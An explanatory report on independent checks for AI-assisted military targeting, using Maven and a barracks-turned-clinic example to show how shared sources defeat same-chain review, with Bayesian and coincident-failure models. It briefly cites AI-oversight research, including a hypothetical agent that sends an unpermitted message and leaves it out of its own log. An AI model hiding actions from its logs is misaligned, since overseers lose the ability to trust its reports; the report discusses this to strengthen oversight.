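# Independent verification channels in automated targeting

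## What is an independent check in automated targeting?

Automated targeting uses software to turn sensor data and intelligence records into proposed targets for military attack. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, the United States used a platform called the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In the systems this report covers, a human reviewer must approve or reject each proposal before anyone fires. An independent channel gives the reviewer evidence about the target that does not depend on the sensors, records or models behind the proposal. It might be a separate sensor, a register that another institution keeps, or an observer who hasn't seen the software's proposal.

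### From sensor to strike

A targeting chain is the sequence of sensors, records, software, models and people that turns raw observations into a proposed target. Maven, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, shows how one works.

The platform first collects data from drones, satellites, radars and intercepted signals. In 2024, the deployment at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by CSIS. Computer-vision models then search the video and satellite images for objects of interest, which appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, the models also attach a confidence score to each detection. The score is the model's own estimate of how likely its label is to be right.

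Before a box around a building becomes a target, a person or software has to connect it with what the military already believes about that spot. This fusion step relies on a target database, the official record of sites and their military functions, from which staffs develop strike targets. In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency has long kept such records in a system called MIDB. *Defense Intelligence* (2020), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that MIDB could not meet current needs. Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* described it as manually intensive and more than 30 years old, with a successor on track to take over in early 2026. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), since replaced by a later edition, American doctrine also gives each potential target an electronic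 folder that holds its intelligence, planning and legal information together. This is convenient, but an analyst and a lawyer who open the same folder may both rely on the same mistaken information.

Maven's recommendation algorithm next ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a strike. Military Times reports that the platform also ranks the targets themselves by strategic importance, with the help of Anthropic's AI model Claude. A person then receives the results. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the person's screen might show a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby.

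Approval involves more than one check. In the 2018 doctrine, target vetting determines whether the intelligence describes the target correctly. Vetting is optional, and commanders request it for targets at high risk of mischaracterization, because vetting every target would overwhelm the intelligence agencies. Validation determines whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staffs also keep a no-strike list of protected sites. After approval, the user can order the strike from within Maven and watch its effects through surveillance feeds.

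### Systems that advise and weapons that choose

Unlike Maven, which advises people, an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once activated. This is the Pentagon's definition, as reprinted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can override it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the classification depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

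These definitions come from Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on lethal autonomy. The directive does not cover software that only analyzes intelligence and recommends targets, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways think is a serious gap. They argue that such software has escaped scrutiny because people presume it leaves human judgment intact, when in practice it has already shaped the decision before a human gets involved. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so the rules may change. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that people still routinely conflate the categories.

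The confusion matters because a criticism of one kind of system often does not apply to another. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes this its main point. The worry about an autonomous weapon is that nobody checks the target before the weapon fires. When a system only advises, a person does check the target, and the problem is what information that person has to check it with.

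### The barracks that became a clinic

Suppose that eight years ago, analysts correctly entered a building in the target database as a barracks. The soldiers later left and a clinic moved in, but nobody changed the entry. Now a drone films the building. A model detects an occupied structure with vehicles outside, and the software matches its coordinates to the entry. The reviewer receives a proposal that identifies the building as a barracks with 93 percent confidence and includes a picture.

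Nothing has malfunctioned. The vehicles are real and the coordinates are correct, but the label is out of date. An outdated record also reportedly led to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. If the reviewer is uneasy and wants a second look, what could it consist of?

The reviewer might only look at the same result again, by opening its confidence score, a larger copy of the picture or a written explanation. The explanation would probably be sensible, such as that the building matches a known barracks, but neither it nor the score would be independent evidence. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence, according to a general's remarks to Defense One, recounted by Military Times.

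A second model or analyst could also redo the analysis from the beginning, using the same footage and database entry. This can catch a mismatched coordinate or a red cross on the roof that the first model overlooked. But if the footage contains no such sign, the second analysis will arrive at "barracks" for the same reason as the first.

Both of these are same-chain checks, meaning that their outputs come from the same inputs or models as the original. The remaining option is to make a new observation of the site. A drone could return at mid-morning, when patients are queuing at the door, or somebody in the town could go and look. The health ministry's register of clinics would also work. Although the record is old, the ministry listed the clinic because it was there, so the information reaches the reviewer without passing through the target database.

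A new observation still has to help distinguish a military target from a civilian building. A thermal image taken at night, for example, would show warm bodies inside both a barracks and a clinic with beds.

| Second look | What it shares with the proposal | Could it reveal the clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the score or the explanation | Footage, database entry and model | No |
| Running the same model again | Footage, database entry and model | No |
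| Running another model on the same material | Footage and database entry | Only if the footage holds a sign that the first model missed |
| Flying again by day, with "barracks" on the analyst's screen | Sensor type, and an expectation from the database | Yes, if the analyst takes the patients seriously |
| Flying again by day, with an analyst who hasn't seen the label | Sensor type | Yes, if patients or ambulances are visible |
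| Looking up the health ministry's register | Nothing in the chain | Yes, if the clinic registered |

*Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with AI chatbots, recommends a similar rule. It suggests showing users a second view of their data that shares no intermediate results with the first. In the barracks case, the match between the building and its database entry is an intermediate result, so a new picture that carries the old label is not independent of the first. The study's participants tried to verify data only three times in 60 sessions, which is a reason to build in a check rather than rely on reviewers to seek one.

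### What two checks can share

The stale entry is a shared source, meaning any sensor, dataset, record, definition, model or assumption that both the proposal and the check depend on. A faulty shared source causes a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes two or more supposedly separate parts fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a preprint about software security, lists what automated builders and testers of code can have in common, from training data to the standard they check against, but a targeting chain needs a somewhat different list.

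- Two checks can share a sensor. If a tarpaulin hides the clinic's sign from one camera, it hides the sign from everyone who watches that camera.
- They can share raw data, even where several sensors exist. Suppose both start from footage of one morning, and the clinic was closed that morning.
- They can share the target database. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives the general version of this problem, in which a reviewer and a second model both rely on the same incorrect reference material.
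- Definitions are easy to overlook. If both checks count any guarded compound as military, a clinic with a guard at the gate fails twice, however good the pictures are.
- A common model, or common training data, produces common blind spots. Buying the second model from another company may help less than one would hope, since vendors train on overlapping public data, as Ghanem points out for models that write code.
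- Two checks can run on the same software. A fault in a common mapping layer could put both markers on the wrong roof.
- The last item is people who have already seen the answer. Ghanem argues that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of seeking or weighing other evidence, makes this worse.

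Independence is therefore a property of a pair, as Ghanem treats it, rather than of a single check. The barracks case supports this. Suppose analysts made the database entry because of an informant's report eight years ago. If he hasn't been back since, asking him again gives the reviewer a good check on the drone camera but a useless one on the database, because the entry came from his earlier report.

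Independence also comes in degrees. A second flight with the same type of camera is more independent of the proposal than a rerun of the old footage, but less independent than a visit on foot. In principle, testers can measure the degree by planting known errors, counting how many slip past both stages, and comparing that count with the number expected if the stages failed independently. Counting feeds doesn't measure independence. A platform may draw on 179 sources, but if the word "barracks" comes from a single entry, the other 178 may only confirm that there is a building at those coordinates. An intercepted call about a delivery of vaccines would count as separate evidence even if it appeared on the same screen as the proposal, provided it played no part in producing the proposal.

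### The claim and two doubts about it

The central claim is that a reviewer deciding whether to approve a proposed target needs at least one check that does not come from the sensors, records and models under review.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) applies the same logic to software agents that write their own activity logs. Suppose an agent either sends only the messages it has permission to send, or also sends one without permission and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so reading it more carefully cannot show which one happened, but an independent gateway that records the message can. The reviewer likewise needs to know whether the building is still a barracks or has become a clinic, and the footage, the entry and the score may be the same in both cases.

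A second channel may not be available in time. A thousand targets a day is about one every 86 seconds, and although many reviewers can work in parallel, Rosen and Anderson-Samways concede that the outputs of these systems are difficult to verify independently under time pressure. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigor, but its evidence mostly concerns speed and staffing, such as a series of exercises in which roughly 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. This evidence does not establish how often the targets were correctly identified.

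The doubt about whether there is time for a check is also much stronger in some cases than in others. American doctrine separates deliberate targeting, which schedules action against targets that planners already know about, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours. There may be no time for another flight to check a missile launcher that is about to drive away, but there was plenty of time to check a building that has been in a database for eight years, at least before the war began.

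The other doubt is that a better single system may be worth more than a second channel. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in adverse conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites. Those numbers are old for this field, but anyone with a detector that poor and a limited budget could reasonably fix the detector first. That wouldn't help the clinic, because the detector in that example made no mistake. Keeping the database current would help, and might well prevent more bad strikes than a second drone could. But some entries will be out of date on any given day, and a reviewer can't tell which ones from the entries themselves.

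## Can a reviewer find an error by looking only at what the system shows?

A reviewer can sometimes find an error this way, but only if it has left a trace in the footage, the records or the software's output, however carefully they look. The outdated barracks entry may well have left none. The argument for this is short, so there is room to disagree mainly about how often its premises hold.

### The argument from identical records

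Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) state the argument formally in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. Their preprint examines when a monitor can certify that an AI agent, meaning software that carries out long tasks by itself, still pursues the goal people gave it. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent works, so it also applies to targeting if one replaces "has the agent departed from its goal?" with "has this building stopped being a barracks?"

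Their Proposition 1 rests on two assumptions.

- A1: Two situations can occur that leave exactly the same complete record but call for opposite verdicts.
- A2: The check's output depends only on that record and on settings that stay fixed from case to case.

If A1 and A2 both hold, no such check can be right in every case. In the two situations from A1, the check M reads the same record R, so by A2 it returns the same verdict, M(R). The correct verdicts are opposite, so the check is wrong in one of the situations. More checks of the same record don't help, because each of them also returns the same verdict in both situations, and so does any vote or formula that combines them.

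In the barracks example, R is the footage, the database entry and everything the software works out from them. In one situation soldiers still live in the building, and in the other it has become a clinic. A1 only requires footage that could have come from either situation, such as closed doors and a few parked cars at dawn. It doesn't require the building to look identical down to the pixel in both, which would hardly ever happen. If the footage showed a queue of patients on crutches, A1 would not hold, and a reviewer might find the error by looking at the same footage again.

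One way to judge whether another check is worth adding is to ask which two situations it would tell apart. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that an added monitor lets a group distinguish more only if it separates some pair of situations that all the existing monitors confuse. A fifth model that reads the drone footage might separate trucks from ambulances but be no help at dawn, when neither is present.

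Reviewers can also decline to answer, and some models answer differently from one run to the next, but the argument still holds. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, allow for both in a study of checks on updates to AI agents. Suppose a check approves with probability p, rejects with probability q and abstains with probability a. The barracks and the clinic produce the same record, so these probabilities are the same for both. Approving is wrong for the clinic, rejecting is wrong for the barracks, and p + q = 1 − a, so at least one of the two error rates is (1 − a)/2 or higher. A reviewer who sends back 20 percent of such proposals as undecidable is still wrong at least 40 percent of the time in one of the two situations. The formula counts both errors equally, which a commander need not do. A reviewer who always rejects will never approve a strike on the clinic, but will also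 reject every strike on a barracks with the same record.

Behera and Payal describe the underlying argument as standard, and part of their experiment only confirms that they set it up properly. They built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, one safe and one harmful, with identical records, and all nine checking rules they tried made the same decisions on both members of every pair. The experiment does not show how often such pairs occur in practice. The more interesting result is that a monitor with fresh data on actual harm could tell the deployments apart. After 20,000 attempted observations of each deployment, it correctly classified both deployments in all 272 pairs, where the paper's standard for a correct classification was at least 16 correct runs out of 20. It needed that many observations because it was estimating rates of harm, whereas one look at a waiting room may be enough to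 establish what a building is.

In the meantime, the system could report that it can't tell, instead of showing "93 percent" as it did with the barracks proposal. In *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring software while it runs, a monitor outputs a question mark for as long as its observations are consistent with both an error and no error.

### What the usual displays can reveal

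*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, contains an example in which the display works as intended. A submarine's camera picks up a vessel that the software can't identify. The software gives 28 percent to "training ship", which the paper treats as rather civilian, and 20 percent to "patrol boat". The officer opens a heatmap, which colors the parts of the image that contributed most to a label, and sees that the military label, "patrol boat", comes from the bow. The officer zooms in, recognizes a whaling harpoon, and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat.

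The low scores prompted the officer to look, and the heatmap showed where. Both are same-chain checks, and they were enough because the harpoon was in the picture. This image was chosen for the white paper to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors this way.

Some of the better evidence on confidence scores comes from hospitals. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two models on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, making 303,768 decisions per model in total. In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of one model's positive findings were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1 percent, which is a real improvement but leaves many confident errors.

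Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score can't show a reviewer which proposals are wrong. If the 93 percent is perfectly calibrated, 93 of every 100 proposals with that score are right, but the other seven have the same score. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that a model could be well calibrated on average while giving every image the same number. They also tested 16 pretrained image networks on satellite and aerial pictures and found that calibration got worse in bad conditions. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, mean accuracy fell to 15 percent, yet confidence scores stayed so high that a rule to withhold doubtful answers would have withheld almost none.

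A separate computation on the same images can sometimes detect disturbed inputs, such as dark or blurred images. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), a camera-based predictor's own confidence scored at most 0.543 at telling disturbed inputs from normal ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores from a world model, a network that learns how scenes normally develop, did much better. Such a check would be useful in a targeting chain, but the footage of the clinic was normal.

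Heatmaps did poorly at revealing errors in the hospital study. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, on the theory that a model that relies on other parts of the image is probably wrong. Adding this measure to an error detector based on confidence never raised its score by more than 0.011 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. It made one model's detector worse in Hanoi, because more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to accompany errors at the original hospital but were less likely to in Hanoi. They also point out that in one common network design, the class score is exactly the average of the map's values plus a constant, so the map only shows how that score is distributed over the picture. However, the study reduced each map to a single measure, so it doesn't rule out that an officer could catch an error by recognizing a harpoon under the colored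 patch.

Even then, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look at. If it highlights the cars outside the clinic, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the model took them for army vehicles. The highlighting may also mislead. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. *Feature salience* (2026) attributes the highlights to how much a feature stands out rather than how informative it is. Even an accurate heatmap would not reveal the error in the barracks case, because the heatmap covers only the image and the error is in the database.

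A written justification can at least mention the database. If it reads "matches a barracks recorded eight years ago", the reviewer learns that the proposal depends on an old entry and knows what to check elsewhere. But the text may be wrong about the software's reasons. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which examines tools that put a model's internal state into words, distinguishes an account's origin from its accuracy, since an account can come from that state and still misdescribe it. Even an accurate account would only explain why the software proposed the building. Mahran adds that when a model explains its reasoning in the same stream of text as its answer, the explanation is not an independent channel.

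Links to source records show the reviewer each original entry, with its date and perhaps the informant's name. The reviewer could then discover that the software had misread an entry, or that three supporting reports all repeat one person's claim. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on the records that AI agents leave, says that a well-formed record provides "legibility, not truthfulness". The link to the barracks entry leads to text that the software has already read.

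Li and colleagues give an example in which following a reference does help. In the first months of 2026, roughly one biomedical paper in 277 cited a publication that didn't exist. A reader can't tell from the bibliography whether a complete-looking entry refers to a real paper, but can find out by searching the literature. To check on the clinic in the same way, a reviewer would need to look in the health ministry's register or send someone to the town, rather than follow a link to the barracks entry.

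The last common option is to run the analysis again. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, put trivia and science questions to language models repeatedly and treated disagreement among the answers as a warning. On the same scale as before, where 0.5 is guessing, this method scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied between runs, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for errors that a model repeated every time. Switching to a different model looks more promising. Of the questions on which one model repeated its error every time, a second model did the same on only 9.6 percent. But these were general-knowledge questions, which the second model could answer from its own training. That training is unlikely to include anything about a particular building in a particular town, so a second model checking a target would depend on the same database entry as the first.

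### Where the premises fail

Real records often contain inconsistencies, and a same-chain check can catch some of them. The footage might show an ambulance, or the no-strike list might contain a clinic at the same address under a different spelling. Such a contradiction doesn't refute Proposition 1, because it means that the clinic left a different record from the one a barracks would have left, so A1 doesn't hold for that pair. But if most outdated entries leave a visible contradiction somewhere in the file, a thorough search would prevent most of these errors without much extra work, and the proposition would matter less. Li and colleagues say that anyone who relies on A1 has to establish it for the system in question, and their preprint doesn't do this for targeting. A search that finds nothing should also reassure the reviewer a little, provided a clinic would probably have left something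 to find. A clinic that a drone filmed only once, at dawn, probably wouldn't have.

One objection to A2 is that reviewers know things that aren't in the file. In another of HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's scenarios, an officer guarding a camp may hear something over the radio that never reaches the software, and can act on it before the software recommends anything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that experts might use their knowledge of the field and the context to evaluate outputs. In its framework, catching errors depends partly on whether the errors are detectable and partly on whether the overseer can detect them.

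A reviewer's general expertise can't separate two cases that left the same record. Familiarity with whaling harpoons, for example, helps an officer read a picture, but that knowledge is the same whether the building is a barracks or a clinic. A reviewer who drove past the clinic last month can tell the difference, because their memory is an independent channel. A procedure can't count on such luck when hundreds of proposals arrive from towns the reviewer has never seen.

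I expect a commander or a doctor would object that no real check is right in every case and that people use imperfect ones all the time.

Li and colleagues accept this, and allow that statistical monitoring of a record can be useful once somebody has validated it. The gain from confidence scores in Hanoi is an example. But suppose that 100 buildings all have the record described here, and that two are clinics and the rest are barracks. A reviewer who approved every strike would be right 98 times. Checking the record wouldn't help the reviewer pick out the clinics, because it is the same for all 100 buildings. Rejecting ten proposals at random would spare an average of 0.2 clinics and 9.8 barracks.

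A same-chain check can do more when the records differ. If eight-year-old entries are wrong more often than last year's, the reviewer can use the date to decide which buildings deserve another flight. Choosing where to look again is probably the best use of most of these displays. In the camp scenario, for example, the software gives similar scores to "playing" and "running" for a distant group of people, so the officer points another camera at them, and the new picture shows children playing.

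### How far the argument reaches

Li and colleagues also show that additional information is enough for a correct verdict if and only if no two situations with the same record and the same additional information require opposite verdicts. Another flight would not be enough if the clinic is closed for a holiday, nor would the ministry's register if the clinic never registered. The reviewer therefore needs information from outside the record, but even a fully independent source may not settle the question.

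Proposition 1 doesn't require that source to be a person, either, so a second camera would satisfy it. Li and colleagues do conclude that human judgment can't be eliminated, but for a different reason, which is that people or institutions must have the authority to set a system's goals.

A reviewer can check some facts from the file alone, such as whether the proposal's coordinates match those in the database entry. It is harder to tell whether the building is still a barracks, because it can change hands without any change in the file. For facts like that, a reviewer who must never approve the wrong building needs a second channel. If some errors are tolerable, the value of a second channel depends on how often the file is wrong and how often both channels are wrong together.

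## How much does a second check add when it shares errors with the first?

A second check can add a great deal or nothing, depending on how often it is wrong about the same targets as the first. Bayes' rule gives the confidence that two reports together justify about a single target, while a model that NASA published in 1985 gives the share of errors that get past both checks across many targets.

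### Counting one report twice

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A reviewer who thinks a building is equally likely to be a barracks or a clinic starts at odds of 1 to 1. Each new report multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that report if the building is a barracks divided by the probability of getting it if it is a clinic. Suppose a camera's software labels 90 percent of barracks and 10 percent of clinics "military". A "military" label then has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. The odds become 9 to 1, so the reviewer should be 90 percent sure that the building is a barracks.

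Now a threat assessment appears beside the label, and the software has computed it wholly from the label. The reviewer already has the label, so what matters is how probable the assessment is given the label:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR(label) × LR(assessment, given the label)

The assessment follows from the label whichever kind of building it is, so the last ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1. A reviewer who mistakes the assessment for a second sighting multiplies by 9 again, gets odds of 81 to 1, and is 98.8 percent sure. That reviewer expects one such building in 82 to be a clinic, when the actual rate is one in ten.

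Many second checks fall between a copy and a fresh look. Suppose an analyst copies the label half the time and otherwise looks at the building afresh, with the same accuracy as the camera. After a "military" label, the analyst will agree for 95 percent of barracks and 55 percent of clinics. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and raises the reviewer's confidence from 90 to 94 percent. If the analyst copies 80 percent of the time, agreement raises it only to about 91.5 percent.

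Disagreement keeps its full value because this analyst can disagree only after a fresh look. A "civilian" verdict therefore still has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, which brings the odds back to even. A reviewer who suspects copying should discount the analyst's agreement but not their objections.

A shared source also limits how much any number of checks can add. Suppose an old database still lists one clinic in 20 as a barracks, and every check repeats the database entry. Then all the checks will agree on "barracks" for at least 5 percent of clinics, so their combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.05, or 20. A reviewer who starts from even odds can therefore never justifiably be more than 95.2 percent confident that a building is a barracks.

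### How sensor networks guard against double counting

This mistake can happen in a network of sensors without any person involved. Suppose a radar station has estimated a vehicle's position to within about 10 meters. It sends its estimate to a second station, which hasn't detected the vehicle and sends the same estimate back. If the first station treats the returned estimate as new and combines it with its own, the standard formula gives an error of about 7 meters. After four such exchanges the formula gives 2.5 meters, although neither station has taken a new measurement.

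In real networks, each station adds some data of its own, and engineers often don't know how much two estimates have in common. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists three situations where this happens: combining tracks from separate filters, running a network without a central node, and reusing an old map. Two trackers that start from the same map share its mistakes, much as in the barracks case. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, adds that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in groups of cooperating robots, where engineers would most like to combine estimates.

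Covariance intersection is a cautious way to combine estimates when nobody knows how their errors are related. Let P₁ and P₂ be the variances of two estimates, meaning their average squared errors. If the errors are independent, the variance P of the best combination satisfies

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂

Covariance intersection uses weights that add up to one:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂, with ω between 0 and 1

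An engineer chooses ω to make the result as precise as possible. If both estimates have a variance of 1, the independence formula gives a combined variance of 1/2, while covariance intersection gives 1, which is no improvement on either estimate alone. Likewise, the radar station's error would stay at 10 meters no matter how many times it received its own estimate back.

Covariance intersection can still improve precision when two sensors are precise in different dimensions. Suppose a camera measures a vehicle's direction with a variance of 1 and its distance with a variance of 100, and a radar does the reverse. In two dimensions the variances become matrices, but here the formula applies to each dimension separately. With ω at one half, the combined variance is about 2 in both dimensions. If the sensors' errors were independent, it would be about 1.

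The method guarantees that the combined estimate won't overstate its precision, whatever the true correlation, as long as the two original estimates don't overstate theirs. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other method gives a tighter bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. For three or more, a tighter bound may exist. If the two estimates really were independent, the method understates the precision of the combined estimate. Some newer methods reduce this understatement by calculating the most information that two estimates could share and removing only that.

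In a targeting chain, covariance intersection helps with a vehicle's position but not with an outdated label. A database entry of "barracks" with no stated uncertainty overstates its precision, so the method's guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Why separate checks fail on the same cases

Two checks can make correlated errors even if neither has seen the other's work. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied the practice of having several teams write the same program separately and combining the versions' outputs by vote. Their model shows that versions written in isolation generally won't have the independent failures engineers hoped for, because some inputs are harder than others.

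Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. For any one input, two separately written versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over inputs and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between them. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if essentially every input is equally hard. If one version has just failed, the input was probably a hard one, which makes it likelier that the other version failed too.

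Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect of shared errors with two coins. Before each toss of the pair, one of two equally likely conditions is chosen at random. Each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under the other. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26 percent of the time, rather than the 25 percent expected if they were independent.

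The independence formula is much further off when failures are rare and concentrated in a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an invented program with five possible inputs, one of which accounts for 99 percent of use and never causes a failure. A single version fails 0.58 percent of the time, and two versions fail together 0.37 percent of the time. Independence would predict 0.0034 percent, which is too low by a factor of about 110. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, engineers who want fewer than one failure in a billion would need 17 versions, while the independence formula gives five. The inputs and difficulty levels in these examples are assumptions chosen for illustration, so the examples don't establish how large the error usually is.

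In targeting, the two stages do different jobs. Let b(x) be the chance that the chain makes a wrong proposal in case x, and t(x) the chance that the check misses it. Ghanem uses the same pair of functions for software that one model writes and another tests. The rate at which errors pass both stages is

P(error passes) = E[b·t] = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b,t)

The covariance, Cov(b,t), is positive when the check tends to be weakest in the cases where the chain errs most. Blurred footage, an unusual building or an old database entry could have this effect.

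The formula assumes that, within a single case, the chain's error and the check's miss are independent. This is reasonable only if x includes everything that could affect both, such as whether the database entry is out of date. For a clinic that the database still lists as a barracks, b(x) and t(x) may both be close to 1 if the check relies on the same entry.

### A thousand proposals

Suppose a chain produces 1,000 proposals. In the 950 ordinary cases, the chain is wrong 1 percent of the time, and the check misses 5 percent of the errors. In the 50 hard cases, the chain is wrong 40 percent of the time, and the check misses 80 percent of the errors.

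The ordinary cases yield 9.5 wrong proposals, of which about 0.5 pass the check. The hard cases yield 20, of which 16 pass. Altogether, 29.5 proposals are wrong and about 16.5 of them pass.

The check's average miss rate over all cases is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 80%, or 8.75%. If its misses were unrelated to difficulty, the check would let through 29.5 × 8.75%, or about 2.6 wrong proposals. The remaining 13.9 come from the covariance.

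The coincident-failure ratio compares the two numbers. It is the observed rate at which errors pass both stages, divided by the rate expected if the stages failed independently:

ρ = P(error passes) / (P(wrong proposal) × P(check misses))

The ratio here is 16.5/2.6, or about 6.4. Independent errors would give a ratio of 1, and a ratio below 1 would mean that the check performs best on the cases the chain handles worst. For comparison, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured an excess of about 3.7 over independence among programs written by AI agents.

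Ghanem points out that ρ also equals the check's miss rate on the chain's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors planted independently. In the example those rates are 56 percent and 8.75 percent. The difference explains how a check can do well in testing and badly in use. Testers who plant mistakes at random across the 1,000 cases will mostly plant them in ordinary ones, where the check works, but the chain makes two thirds of its mistakes in the hard cases.

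Making the check perfect on ordinary cases would let it catch less than one more wrong proposal per thousand. Reducing its miss rate on hard cases from 80 to 60 percent would let it catch four more. If someone can recognize the hard cases in advance, a fresh observation of just those 50 sites, with a miss rate of 10 percent, would reduce the number of wrong proposals missed from 16.5 to about 2.

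Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than one might expect, and it can let more errors through if the reviewers vote. Suppose three checks like the one in the example judge every proposal separately and the majority decides. In a hard case, the majority misses an error 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a single check, and the number of wrong proposals that pass rises from 16.5 to 18. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in software, where adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win on inputs that most versions get wrong. If any one of the three checks can block a strike, about 10 wrong proposals pass, but this rule also blocks more correct ones.

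### The beta-factor

Safety engineers have a rougher tool for the same problem, called the beta-factor. They split a component's failures into those that affect it alone and those whose cause also disables its backup. Beta (β) is the share with a common cause. If each of two components fails with probability Q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose two pumps each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts, and β is 10 percent. The chance that both fail from a common cause is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that both fail independently is less than 1 in a million. The second pump therefore reduces failures by a factor of about 10, compared with 1,000 if all failures were independent. A third pump exposed to the same common causes adds almost nothing, because it doesn't reduce common-cause failures. However many pumps there are, the improvement can't exceed a factor of 1/β.

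The idea applies loosely to a targeting chain. If 40 percent of wrong proposals come from outdated database entries, and the check relies on the same entries, it will miss all of those proposals. Even if it misses only 5 percent of the rest, it will miss 43 percent of all wrong proposals. To lower that rate substantially, the staff would have to fix the entries or use a check that doesn't rely on them.

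The beta-factor model is convenient because it needs only one extra number, but it assumes that every common cause disables everything. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) describes an alternative, Atwood's model, which also allows for events that disable some components and spare others. It needs three parameters however large the system is. Its main weakness is that engineers find it hard to connect those parameters to anything they have observed. β is hard to estimate in targeting for a similar reason, since somebody would have to know why past proposals were wrong.

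The pumps also show why coincident-failure ratios can mislead. Their ratio is about 101, compared with 6.4 in the targeting example, because the pumps rarely fail. Yet the backup pump fails in only 10 percent of the first pump's failures, while the check misses 56 percent of the chain's errors. When two systems have different error rates, it is safer to compare how often the second stage fails when the first has failed. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, find a related problem in several common measures of correlated failure between AI agents. The measures can rank pairs of agents in the wrong order when the agents being compared fail at different rates.

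### Checks that fail in different places

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws on the same pool of methods, so what is hard for one team is hard for all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the methods differ. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

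Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative if method A performs poorly mainly where method B performs well, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent versions would.

In the example, a check that misses 9 percent of errors in ordinary cases and 4 percent in hard ones would still have an average miss rate of 8.75 percent.

| Check | Misses in ordinary cases | Misses in hard cases | Wrong proposals that pass, of 29.5 | Ratio |
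|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggles where the chain does | 5% | 80% | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Unrelated to difficulty | 8.75% | 8.75% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
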